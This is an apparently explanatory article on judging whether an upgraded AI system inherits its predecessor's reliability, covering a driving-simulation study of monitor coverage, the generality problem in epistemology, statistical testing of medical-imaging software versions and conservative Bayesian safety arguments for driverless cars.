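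Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. It first drove each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the trip and let the monitor brake only during the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor could therefore prevent crashes but not cause any, for example by braking suddenly in front of another car.

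The table compares the two safest controllers, C2 and C5. Crash rates are per 100 kilometres.

| Traffic | Controller alone, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | With monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50 → 29 | 76% → 57% | 12.0 → 12.5 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 48 → 32 | 73% → 54% | 13.0 → 14.7 |
| Twice the vehicles | 69 → 51 | 75% → 60% | 17.3 → 20.4 |
| Twice as many of both | 74 → 55 | 74% → 60% | 19.2 → 22.0 |

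Without the monitor, C5 crashed 31% less often than C2 on average, but with the monitor it crashed 13% more often. An engineer who assumed coverage had stayed the same would have predicted 10.7 crashes per 100 kilometres for C5 with the monitor, but the actual figure was 17.4.

In default traffic, the monitor prevented 38 of C2's 50 crashes and about 16.5 of C5's 29. Nearly all of C5's improvement came from avoiding crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. With twice as many vehicles, switching from C2 to C5 increased the crashes that the monitor could not prevent from about 17 to 20 per 100 kilometres.

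The fall in coverage, by 14 to 19 percentage points, is the clearest result. The increase in the vehicle's crash rate is less certain, especially in default traffic, where it was only 4%. The five controllers came from successive stages of training, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Further training did not always make the vehicle less safe, since with the monitor, C5 was safer than C1 at every level of traffic. Even the best controller crashed far more often than would be allowed on a public road. Terrosi and colleagues present the results as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

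The formula also applies to people who check a system's outputs. In the clinic, staff who checked every child's X-ray caught 40 of the old version's 56 errors, a coverage of 71%, but only 4 of the new version's 36, or 11%. Coverage depends on the system's version as well as the checker, so a developer has to test the new version and its checker together.

### What a track record supports

Before anyone has tested the new version with its users or monitor, the main reason to trust it is the record of earlier versions. A track record supports trust in a type of process, such as reading mammograms with a certain product, so it supports trust in an upgrade only if the new version belongs to the same type. How to decide which type a process belongs to is an older philosophical problem.

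Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and justifiably believes that there is a maple near the house. But the exact sequence of events in her eyes and brain happens only once, and reliability is a tendency that only a repeatable type of process can have.

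The process that formed Smith's belief belongs to many types. She used sight, judged a tree from the shape of its leaves, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. Sight is fairly reliable, recognising maples by their leaves is more reliable, and identifying trees behind solid obstructions is generally unreliable. The generality problem is to say which type has to be reliable for the belief to be justified.

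Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a general principle, to give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and to rest on reliability instead of another standard, such as the quality of the evidence. They argue that the obvious candidates fail:

- Everyday categories are too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has.
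- Scientific categories do not single out one type. A pot of water coming to the boil at sea level is an example of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling and of a liquid boiling.
- The narrowest type, which includes only cases with the same causes and the same resulting belief, makes some lucky guesses justified. Someone might identify an elm by counting the notches on a leaf and applying absurd numerology. If only elms have leaves like that, this type of process is perfectly reliable.
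- Context helps when a driver has just listed three ways to start an old car and then calls one of them reliable. But people usually say that someone knows something without having any list of processes in mind.

They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, replies that every plausible theory of justification has the same problem. In his example, a doctor uses a simple decision tree, based on blood pressure, age and heart rate, to judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She knows the tree has been more reliable than doctors. This record seems to justify her belief about the patient, but only if "using this decision tree" is the relevant type.

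In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee replies that Bishop's examples do not create the problem for every theory. In *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, Matheson (2015) argues that evidentialism, which bases justification on the believer's evidence, faces no parallel problem. An overview on PhilArchive describes the question as still open.

Bishop also shows how easily someone can pick a type to suit a conclusion. In one example, Paula does a few thousand simple sums from noon to 4:55, then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. "Beliefs I formed between noon and five" is a highly reliable type, but it does not justify her optimism. A manufacturer would make a similar mistake if it cited a product's accuracy on millions of past images as evidence that a version released yesterday is reliable.

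### New system or same system?

The case for treating a retrained version as new is that retraining changes the model's weights, so the old record comes from a process that no longer runs. A shared product name is weak evidence that two systems work the same way. Hatherley points out that if two hospitals update their copies of a system separately, the copies can give different diagnoses for identical patients. The five controllers in the driving simulation had the same design and purpose, yet a coverage figure for one could be badly wrong for another.

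However, if we took this reasoning to its limit, we could not learn from any record. The narrowest type would be one exact version processing one exact image. Such software usually gives the same answer for the same image every time, so this type is either always right or always wrong, and a user can learn nothing from its reliability about the next patient. Anyone who relies on a record has to generalise from past images to new ones. If that is reasonable, generalising across a small update may be reasonable too.

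Versions of a product often share a developer, a purpose and much of their training data. Their errors can also overlap, as those of the two Transpara versions did. The developer builds and tests releases through a repeatable process, so a long series of good releases is some evidence that the next one will be good.

People also still trust doctors who have changed their minds. Hatherley replies that a doctor can explain why the advice has changed, whereas a minor update can change a model's answers dramatically and affect millions of decisions. This weakens the comparison with doctors, but the evidence from overlapping errors remains. That evidence is strongest for claims about average performance and much weaker for rare cases, where a few new errors can make a large difference.

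Users can judge whether the new version is reliable for their purpose without settling whether the whole system is new. Hatherley observes that reliability can be judged for the general population, a local community or patients with a particular disease, and that these judgments may differ. Which one matters depends on how the user relies on the system. A clinic that accepts the system's readings of adults' X-rays unchecked needs evidence about the new version's errors on adults, and an engineer who relies on a safety monitor needs evidence about the hazards the new controller creates. The new version is continuous with the old one for a given purpose if there is good reason to think the upgrade preserved whatever made the old one reliable for that purpose.

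This practical guide does not solve the generality problem. Bishop denies that a person's choice of policy settles which type matters, because Paula could adopt a policy of trusting whatever she believes between noon and five. Separating her sums from her predictions would reveal the mistake, just as separating adults from children reveals the clinic's mistake. But users could keep dividing cases until each group contained only one, and there is no general rule for where to stop. In practice, they run out of test cases first, and the cautious policy is to keep checking outputs in any group too small to have its own track record.

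## How should an upgrade be tested?

The best way to test an upgrade is to first decide how much worse the new version may be than the old one, then run both on the same cases, and monitor the new version after release. The order matters because people who choose thresholds or subsets of the data after seeing the results can easily choose ones that make the new version look good.

### Record what changed

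Testers first need a list of everything that differs between the versions, which may include the sensor, its processing software, the input resolution, the model, the training data and the decision threshold. Since October 2024, British regulations have required hospitals to keep a register of software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. According to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), a guide from the Royal College of Radiologists, the register must include the current version and the year of its installation. It need not include the decision threshold or the scanner's own software, but hospitals should record both because a change in either can alter the results as much as a new model can.

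Version numbers are a poor guide to how much the software has changed. The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used Transpara 1.7.3 without recalibration. The manufacturer had stated that this release uses the same algorithm as version 1.7.0, which a large Swedish trial had used. A hospital could easily check such a statement by running both releases on a few hundred stored mammograms. If nothing relevant has changed, the scores should be nearly identical.

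Many updates combine several changes. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) describes a series of updates to Celsus, a mammogram reader used in Moscow. The fourth update used a different network architecture, more training data and new training techniques, and added new types of finding. Accuracy improved further, but the result cannot show which change was responsible.

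### Run both versions on the same cases

If testers run the old and new versions on different cases, they cannot tell whether the new version is better or its cases were easier. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, software that looks for blood clots in the lungs had a sensitivity of 84.6% in one period and 90.9% in a later one. The periods covered only 59 and 46 scans, of different patients, so chance or more obvious clots could explain the rise.

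Those figures also leave out scans that the software did not process, 13 in the first period and 6 in the second. A version that gives no answer for difficult scans can look more accurate than one that attempts them all. Testers should therefore report these failures separately and include them when calculating how many patients the system would miss.

Both versions also need to be scored against the same list of findings. In *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography*, an update changed how the software divided clusters of nodules in ultrasound scans. The old version counted 176 nodules in 110 patients and the new one counted 194 in the same patients, so accuracy per nodule has a different denominator for each version. A fixed list drawn up by a doctor would avoid this problem.

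Suitable cases are hard to collect in cancer screening because it can take years to find out which women had cancer. One solution is to use tests designed for people. The British breast screening programme requires everyone who reads its mammograms to join a quality scheme called PERFORMS. According to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*, each test has 60 examinations, and readers learn afterwards how they compare with their colleagues.

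*Keeping AI on track* by Taib, James and colleagues (2025), cited by Larsen and colleagues, used this scheme to compare two successive versions of the mammography AI Lunit INSIGHT MMG. The team ran both versions on 600 examinations from ten PERFORMS tests, which more than 1,200 people had also read. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Specificity was 87.4% for the old version and 88.2% for the new one, compared with an average of 79.0% for the human readers.

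This method is quick, and the answers are already known. However, the tests contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, and human readers may recall more women in a test than they would at work. The comparison between the two versions is therefore more dependable than the comparison with human readers. Six hundred examinations are also too few to reveal a rare failure.

Testers also need to decide whether the software must mark the right place. If they score each breast as a whole, software that marks harmless tissue in a breast with cancer gets credit for finding the cancer. To examine this problem, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, scored 1,200 mammograms both by breast and by lesion in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*. Scoring an upgrade by lesion can reveal that the new version flags the same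 women for different reasons.

Comparing two versions on the same cases can also reveal opposite changes in two outputs of one product. Carey's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* describes a late-2025 conference talk about software that measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease. Radiologists at University Hospitals in Cleveland ran versions 1.3 and 1.4 on chest scans of 110 patients, ten of whom had a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open). The old version found none of the stents and the new one found eight. But among patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5, and 18 patients moved from the moderate to the minimal risk category.

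The lower scores alone do not prove that the new version was wrong, because the old version's scores could have been too high. A separate reference measurement, such as a dedicated heart scan, would provide stronger evidence. Carey's *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates* reports that the evidence, including radiologists' preferences, favoured the old version in 58.2% of cases, and that radiologists rejected both results in six cases. This supports the hospital's concern, although the radiologists' preferences were subjective.

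### Cross both models with both kinds of image

When the sensor and the model change together, comparing the old system with the new one cannot separate their effects. Testers can do this by running each model on images from each sensor. Suppose a carmaker mounts an old and a new camera side by side, records 1,000 scenes with both, and counts the errors:

| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
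| Old model | 100 | 140 |
| New model | 90 | 60 |

The full upgrade reduces the number of errors from 100 to 60. The new camera alone adds 40 errors, and the new model alone removes 10. If these effects added up, the full upgrade would produce 130 errors, 70 more than it does. The difference comes from using the new camera and the new model together. They may work better together because, for instance, the carmaker trained the new model on images from the new camera.

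The effect of the new camera therefore depends on the model, since it adds 40 errors with the old model and removes 30 with the new one. If the carmaker cannot change everything at once, it should install the new model first, because the old model with the new camera is the worst combination.

Measures such as AUSC, PVS and the correctness-flip rate cover only one row of such a table, because they compare an unchanged model's answers to different inputs. The Scottish mammography study is similar, since the scanner's software changed while the AI stayed the same.

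A developer can use the same method to separate the effect of more training data from that of a new architecture, by training each architecture on each dataset. It should also retrain the old model with another random seed to see how many predictions flip without any upgrade. Hospitals usually cannot do either because they don't have the training data.

### Choose slices before seeing the results

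An overall improvement can hide a loss in a small slice of the test data, so testers should compare the versions slice by slice. But if they test 20 independent slices in which nothing has changed, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one apparent change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Someone who searches the results freely can therefore often find a slice that appears to support the conclusion they want.

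A written plan limits this freedom. It should name the slices where an error would do the most harm or where users rarely check the system, and state what result would stop the release. Testers can still explore other slices, but they should confirm any surprising result on new cases. If the possible loss is serious, it may be wise to delay the release until they have.

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* is a good model for testing an upgrade, although it compares AI with human readers rather than one version of a system with another. An outside research organisation wrote and carried out the analysis plan. The paper reports results for different makes of mammography equipment and separates the verified results from analyses the researchers added later.

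### Could the flips be chance?

McNemar's test compares two versions on the same cases. It uses only the flips, since they alone determine the difference in accuracy. If the versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be positive as negative, like the toss of a coin. With *P* positive and *N* negative flips, the test calculates

(*P* − *N*)²/(*P* + *N*).

If the versions are equally accurate, this value averages about 1 and exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a result above 3.84 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

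If a slice of 400 night-time images has 18 positive and 12 negative flips, the new version gets six more images right, an improvement of 1.5 percentage points. McNemar's test gives (18 − 12)²/30 = 1.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 36% of the time, so the result is too weak to show that the two versions differ in accuracy on night-time images.

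Even 20 positive and 10 negative flips would not be a significant result, with a test statistic of 3.33, while 21 and 9 would be, at 4.8. If the true rates of both kinds of flip match those in this slice, testers need about 2,600 images for an 80% chance of a significant result. A carmaker that expects small changes at night therefore needs many more night-time images than an ordinary test set contains.

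A few cases can be enough to show a difference when all the flips go one way. In the calcium study, eight stents were newly detected and none were lost, which gives a value of 8. The Norwegian comparison of Transpara had 58 positive and 11 negative flips among screen-detected cancers. This gives a value of 32, which is strong evidence that the new version gave more of these cancers the top score.

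Testers have to count correct answers, not just positive ones. *NETest® 2.0* applies McNemar's test to two versions of a blood test for tumours on 754 cases and reports a value of 36.2. Accuracy rose from 72% to 89%, so applying McNemar's test to correct answers would give at least 48. The published test may instead have compared how often each version gave a positive result.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no worse"

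McNemar's test gives the same value, 1.2, if the night-time slice has 18 negative and 12 positive flips. The new version is then 1.5 points less accurate, but a report could still describe the difference as not significant. A very small test set will almost always give this result, because it cannot detect even a serious loss.

A non-inferiority test asks whether the evidence rules out a loss larger than a stated margin. The testers first choose the largest loss they would accept. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, *d* = (*P* − *N*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of images. A common approximation is

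*d* ± 1.96 × √(*P* + *N* − (*P* − *N*)²/*n*)/*n*.

The new version passes only if the lower end of the interval is above the negative of the margin, for example above −2 points when the margin is 2 points.

| Flips in 400 images | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval (points) | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 positive, 12 negative | +1.5 | −1.2 to +4.2 | Fails | Passes |
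| 12 positive, 18 negative | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.2 | Fails | Fails |

In the first row, the new version passes with a margin of 2 points even though the test could not show that it is better. It fails with a margin of 1 because the slice is too small to rule out a loss of that size, so the failure does not prove that it is worse. Testers who picked the margin after seeing these results could decide whether the new version passes.

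In the Norwegian study, Larsen and colleagues found no difference between versions in the share of interval cancers that received the top score, because 23 cancers gained it with the new version and 24 lost it. But with only 200 interval cancers, the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 6. The study therefore shows that the new version is no worse for these women only if a programme would accept a loss of more than 7 points.

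The margin should be based on how much harm it would allow. In a programme with 1,000 cancers a year, a margin of 1 point in sensitivity allows up to ten additional misses a year. But a small margin requires many cases. If the two versions are equally good and differ on 7.5% of cases, the test needs about 5,900 cancers to give the upgrade an 80% chance of passing with that margin. The Norwegian study had 737 screen-detected cancers from ten years of screening at two centres. Most hospitals would have to pool their data or accept a larger margin, and they should state which they have chosen.

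If each version only has to be within 1 point of the last, a model could lose almost 5 points over five updates without failing a test. Testers can prevent this by also comparing each release with a fixed earlier version. They should examine individual negative flips as well, because both tests count missing a barely visible lesion and missing an obvious tumour as one error each.

### Refit the threshold on separate data

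A better version can need a very different threshold, as happened with CAD4TB in tuberculosis screening. Testers should first record what happens at the old threshold, because some users will keep it. They should then choose a new threshold using one set of labelled cases and measure its performance on another. A threshold chosen on the test cases partly fits their accidental features, so it will probably do worse on new patients.

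The Moscow testing programme's calibration test used 100 mammograms, half of them with suspicious findings. The programme chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, and apparently measured accuracy on the same images. With 50 positive cases, moving the threshold past one of them changes sensitivity by 2 percentage points. If a system failed, the programme told its developers to update it and retake the test, which gives them repeated chances to pass by luck.

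In Moscow, the AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91 during the programme. The choice of threshold cannot explain this increase, and chance alone probably cannot either. But the reported rise in sensitivity, from 62% to 85%, is a less certain guide to later performance. The paper also lists the software's developer among its affiliations, which is another reason to test the upgrade on separate data.

de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, kept the two sets apart in the Scottish study. With a separate threshold for each version of the scanner software, the AI would have recalled 47 of 138 interval cancers (34.1%) in addition to most cancers that the screening had found. Including interval cancers is important when choosing a threshold, because cancers that people have already found cannot show what the software would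 add.

Comparing versions at the same workload can also help. The newer Transpara gave its top score to slightly more of the Norwegian examinations than the older one. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that version 1.7 derives its ten-point score from a finer scale of 0 to 98. With a similar scale for the new version, researchers could raise its cut-off until it flagged only as many examinations as the old one, then recount the cancers among those flagged.

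### When the test images no longer fit

Archived images from an old sensor can show whether the new model still works for customers who keep that sensor. They cannot show how the system will perform with a new sensor, because enlarging them does not add the detail that the new sensor records. The archive may also cover too few devices. The 100 mammograms in Moscow dated from 2018 to 2020 and came from three manufacturers' machines, while the software later processed images from ten.

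Shrinking new images to the old resolution is a rough substitute for using images from the old sensor. Averaging each block of four pixels into one halves random noise if the noise in each pixel is independent, so the shrunken image may be cleaner than a real one from the old camera. It also keeps the effects of the new camera's colours, lens and processing.

Testers can check whether shrunken new images are a suitable substitute for real old ones by recording a small set of scenes with both sensors. If the old model gives different scores for the two sets of images, the shrunken ones are unsuitable. Recording scenes twice is easy with cameras on a car but harder with X-rays, because a second exposure gives the patient more radiation. When only the processing software has changed, a hospital can run the same raw data through both versions, if it has kept the data.

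A larger training set can include images from the test. Suppose the old version is 91% accurate on unseen images and the new version is 90% accurate. If a fifth of the test images are in the new training data and the new version gets 99% of those right, it scores 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 90% = 91.8% on the test. It then appears better than the old version, even though it is less accurate on unseen images.

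The thyroid study shows how this can happen without any intent to mislead. The manufacturer improved its software partly with data from Mainz, where the study took place. The researchers then ran the update on saved scans from their first 110 patients. Those scans may have been among the training data. The updated software agreed with the doctor on 178 of 194 nodules in the old scans and 32 of 33 in new patients. The new patients provide the fairer test, but 33 nodules are too few to establish the update's accuracy.

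The paper *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* states that no one had used its data to train, validate or test any AI model. This statement is useful, but the developer should also search for both duplicate images and duplicate patients, because two X-rays of the same person can share features that make the second one easier to classify. The safest test cases are those collected after the developer finished assembling the training data.

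Sharper images can also reveal errors in the reference labels. If experts labelled blurred images, they may have missed a small lesion that is visible in the new ones. When the new version detects that lesion, the detection is counted as a false alarm. Labels based on biopsies or later diagnoses are less affected than labels based only on the image.

Reviewing only the new version's apparent mistakes would introduce another bias. Suppose experts re-examine the 12 negative flips in the night-time slice and find that five have wrong labels. In a yes-or-no task, correcting a label turns a negative flip into a positive one, so the totals become 23 positive and 7 negative flips. McNemar's test then gives 8.5, which looks like clear evidence of improvement. But if five of the original 18 positive flips also have wrong labels, correcting those too returns the totals to 18 and 12.

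The experts should therefore review both kinds of flip without knowing which version gave which answer. They should also review a sample of cases where the versions agree, since both versions may repeat the same mistake in the labels.

### Run the new version silently, then monitor it

Stored images cannot fully represent the patients or roads that a system will encounter in future. Before the new version affects any decision, a hospital can run it in the background on current patients while staff keep using the old one. The Royal College of Radiologists calls this shadow mode and gives an example protocol for software that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays.

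Doctors do not have to recheck every image in shadow mode. If the versions disagree on 50 of 1,000 X-rays in a yes-or-no task, doctors can determine which is more accurate by reviewing only those 50. They still need to review some of the other 950 to estimate how often both versions are wrong.

A silent run cannot show how people will respond to the new version, so the college recommends repeating the audit once the software is in use. The simplest audit covers only the X-rays that the AI flags for a collapsed lung. This shows how many flags are correct but not how many cases the AI misses. A fuller audit involves searching all radiology reports for the condition and having experts examine any case where the report and the AI disagree.

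The hospital should also decide what change will trigger an investigation. In the college's example, disagreement between the AI and human readers rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which could prompt a review of those cases and closer monitoring. Each audit needs about 320 X-rays to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant change of this size, and with 100 the chance is much lower.

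The Moscow programme had an expert review 20 random examinations a month in 2021 and 80 a month in 2022. If the AI makes a serious error in 5% of examinations, a random sample of 20 will contain no such error 36% of the time, and a sample of 80 less than 2% of the time. The larger sample is therefore much more likely to reveal common problems, but both are too small to detect rare ones reliably.

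Disagreement between the old and new versions is a warning, even before anyone knows which is right. The college describes an audit of software that measures lung nodules, in which the two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change their follow-up. The guidance cites no published study for this case, so it illustrates what an audit can find but doesn't establish how often updates have such effects.

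A hospital also needs a way to return to the old version. In Cleveland, the vendor had installed the calcium software's update across the whole system, and when radiologists found the lower scores, reverting was not automatic. They stopped relying on the updated software while they discussed a solution with the vendor. A hospital can reduce this risk by agreeing before an update that the old version, with its old threshold, will stay available until the new one passes its first live audit.

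## How much of an earlier safety record counts for the new version?

A test set can measure errors that occur in one case out of a hundred, but not failures that occur once in a million kilometres of driving. Claims about such rare failures rest mainly on operating experience, and after an upgrade most of that experience comes from older versions. It can still count as evidence if there is good reason to believe that the new version is no worse, but this is hard to justify for a retrained network.

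### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, such as a kilometre of driving, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find a 95% upper bound on *p*, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

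*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, 3 million kilometres without a failure support an upper bound of one failure per million kilometres. If the developer then upgrades the detector and restarts the count, 100,000 kilometres without a failure support a weaker bound of 30 failures per million kilometres. The new version may be safer than the old one, but its record is still too short to confirm this.

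US drivers average about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match this average. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 4,000 miles a month, would take almost six years to cover that distance, and the developer would have to leave the system unchanged throughout.

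### Adding confidence that the new version is no worse

Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). Applied to a retrained network, this rule would discard the whole record at every release. Salako and colleagues consider it too strict. They accept that a small change can make a system much less reliable, but they argue that this is rare, so the old record remains relevant. It is difficult, however, to work out how much that record should count.

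Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, offer a way to do this. In its simplest form, the argument has three steps:

1. State a bound for the old system and the confidence in it, for example 95% confidence that it fails at most once per million kilometres.
2. State the confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, for example 90%.
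3. Add the doubts. The new system can exceed the bound only if at least one of the first two statements is false, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%.

This leaves at least 85% confidence that the new system also fails at most once per million kilometres. In general, if confidence is 1 − *α* in the old bound and *c* in the comparison, confidence in the same bound for the new system is at least *c* − *α*. This holds even if the two doubts are related. On their own, 100,000 failure-free kilometres with the new version would give only about 10% confidence in that bound.

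These percentages are degrees of belief, whereas the 95% in the rule of three is how often the procedure gives a true bound. Converting one into the other requires a starting belief about the failure rate. Someone who starts out believing every rate is equally likely would get almost exactly the same bound, 3/*n*.

Nothing in the three steps limits how bad the new system could be in the remaining 15% of cases. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with 99% confidence that an old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act) and 90% confidence that its replacement is no worse. That leaves a doubt of 11%, which could all belong to a replacement that fails every time. A few successful tests rule out such a disaster:

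| Demands handled without failure | Worst-case chance of failing on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

However, further testing cannot lower the worst-case figure below 0.1%, because a cautious assessor can always suppose that the old system fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands and that the new one is just as reliable. Lowering it further requires knowing more about the old system. If the assessor were also 50% confident that the old system contained no faults at all, 10,000 demands without a failure would lower the worst-case figure to 0.0037%. Such confidence may be reasonable for a simple program that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but hardly for a neural network that interprets images.

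This method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a complete probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. In the conservative form, an assessor provides only the few statements they can defend, and the method gives the worst result compatible with them.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system probably fails once in 10,000 demands, but has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault that makes it fail once in 100. The new system is the same, except that the fault, if present, causes a failure only once in 500 demands. After 500 demands without a failure, the old system's prior puts the chance of failure on the next demand at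 1.1 in 10,000, while the correct figure is 1.8 in 10,000. The correct figure is higher because the milder fault is more likely to go unnoticed in testing.

Using the old system's record does not always reduce the amount of testing. In one of the paper's examples, with 90% confidence in improvement, the new system must handle 100,000 demands without a failure to support a failure probability of 1.14 in 10,000. A classical calculation that ignores the old system requires only about 40,000. With complete confidence in improvement, the same 100,000 demands support a failure probability of 0.26 in 10,000, and the classical calculation requires 175,000 to support that figure. The comparison is rough because the method that uses the old record gives an expected failure probability, while the classical one gives a 99% upper bound.

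### When a better old record lowers confidence

Salako and colleagues apply the method to a driverless car that should cause at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Before road testing, the company is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than that. In the worst case, the other 10% of probability lies on crash rates just above the target, which take the most miles without a fatal crash to rule out.

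The company therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets the target. If *p* is the target rate and *ε* the stricter one, *n* clean miles multiply these odds by about *e*^((*p* − *ε*)*n*). Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the company needs

*n* = ln(19/9)/(*p* − *ε*) ≈ 75 million miles.

The rule of three would require 300 million miles. Fewer miles are needed here entirely because the company was already 90% confident before the car had driven at all.

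Suppose the company has road-tested an old version. It is 95% confident that the new version is no worse, and 90% confident that each version meets the stricter rate. The table, calculated from the paper's formula, shows how many clean miles the new version then needs to reach 95% confidence that it meets the target.

| Clean miles on the old version | Clean miles needed on the new version |
|---|---|
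| Old version ignored | 75 million |
| 1 million | 81 million |
| 75 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Up to 460 million miles, a longer record for the old version reduces the testing that the new version needs. Beyond that, a longer record increases it. The company's 95% confidence leaves a 5% doubt, and the company has not stated where that doubt lies. In the worst case, all of it falls on the possibility that the old version is exceptionally safe while the new one just misses the target. Each clean mile on the old version makes exceptional safety more likely, which gives this case more weight.

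The slight increase after 1 million miles has a similar cause. In the worst case, part of the confidence in the new version depends on the possibility that the old version fails on every mile, and a single mile without a failure rules that possibility out.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience seldom supports such odd beliefs. But a milder version is plausible for neural networks. If training runs produce networks of varying safety and the old network was unusually safe, the next one is less likely to be as safe.

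Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove both effects by using a stronger premise. They assume that the new version is no worse with probability *φ* whatever the old version's true failure rate is, and call this unconditional improvement. The doubt can then no longer concentrate on the case in which the old version is exceptionally safe. As the old version's clean record grows without limit, the lowest possible confidence in the new version after *n* clean miles of its own approaches

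*φ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*φ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Before the new version has driven at all, *n* is 0 and the formula reduces to *φ*. In the driverless-car example, with a *φ* of 95%, confidence starts at 95%, compared with 90% if the company ignores the old record. After the new version has driven 100 million clean miles, confidence is 98% with the old record and 96% without it. The old record therefore helps most just after an upgrade, when the new version has driven few miles.

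But even an unlimited old record cannot raise the initial confidence above *φ*. A company that sets *φ* at 95% can reach at most 95% confidence, so the safety claim is only as good as the reasons for choosing that number. The proof also covers only the limiting case of an unlimited record, so it does not show how much an old record of ordinary length is worth.

### What could justify confidence in a retrained network?

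Salako and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for improvement. The clearest case is a system that gains an independent safety monitor. The new system should then fail only in situations where the old one also failed, apart from rare design errors in which the monitor itself causes harm. Fixing known defects is weaker evidence because it sometimes introduces new ones. A better development process is also weaker evidence because it produces better systems on average, but a particular new system can still be worse than the old one.

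Retraining does not fit the clearest case, because even a more accurate network usually fails on some inputs that the earlier version handled correctly (negative flips). The developer has to argue that these new failures are less frequent than the ones retraining removed, and there is little data to show this for rare, dangerous failures.

Targeted repairs are also uncertain. A developer might add images of overturned lorries to the training data after a car fails to recognise one. Bishop and colleagues warn that such repairs to machine learning systems do not reliably reduce the failure rate, which may go up and down from one version to the next. For ordinary software, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor who knows only that bug fixes help more often than they harm could use 50% as a cautious value for *c*. Combined with 95% confidence in the old record, this guarantees only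 45% confidence in the new system, which is too low for most safety claims.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that developers may change a car to improve its performance, which does not necessarily make it safer. For example, a new camera that lets the car drive at night may detect more pedestrians in daylight, but the car may also be used for more dangerous journeys.

A developer could instead use its own history as evidence that the next release probably won't reduce safety, but this requires a long record. By the rule of three, 20 harmless releases in a row are compatible with up to about 15% of releases being harmful, and lowering this bound to 5% takes about 60. The developer also has to know that each release was harmless with respect to rare failures, which is difficult to measure.

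Comparing both versions on the same test images provides direct evidence about common errors. It supports a claim about rare failures only if rare failures tend to rise and fall with common errors, which they don't always do. In the simulated car, the controller improved but the crash rate with the safety monitor rose.

The system's design can provide a firmer basis. If the developer keeps the old network running beside the new one, and the car brakes when either detects a pedestrian, the pair cannot miss anyone the old network would have detected. This is close to an unconditional improvement, but only for missed pedestrians. The car also brakes when either network raises a false alarm, and unnecessary braking can cause crashes. The old network must also keep receiving the kind of images it had when it built its record, so a developer that replaces the camera may lose this advantage.

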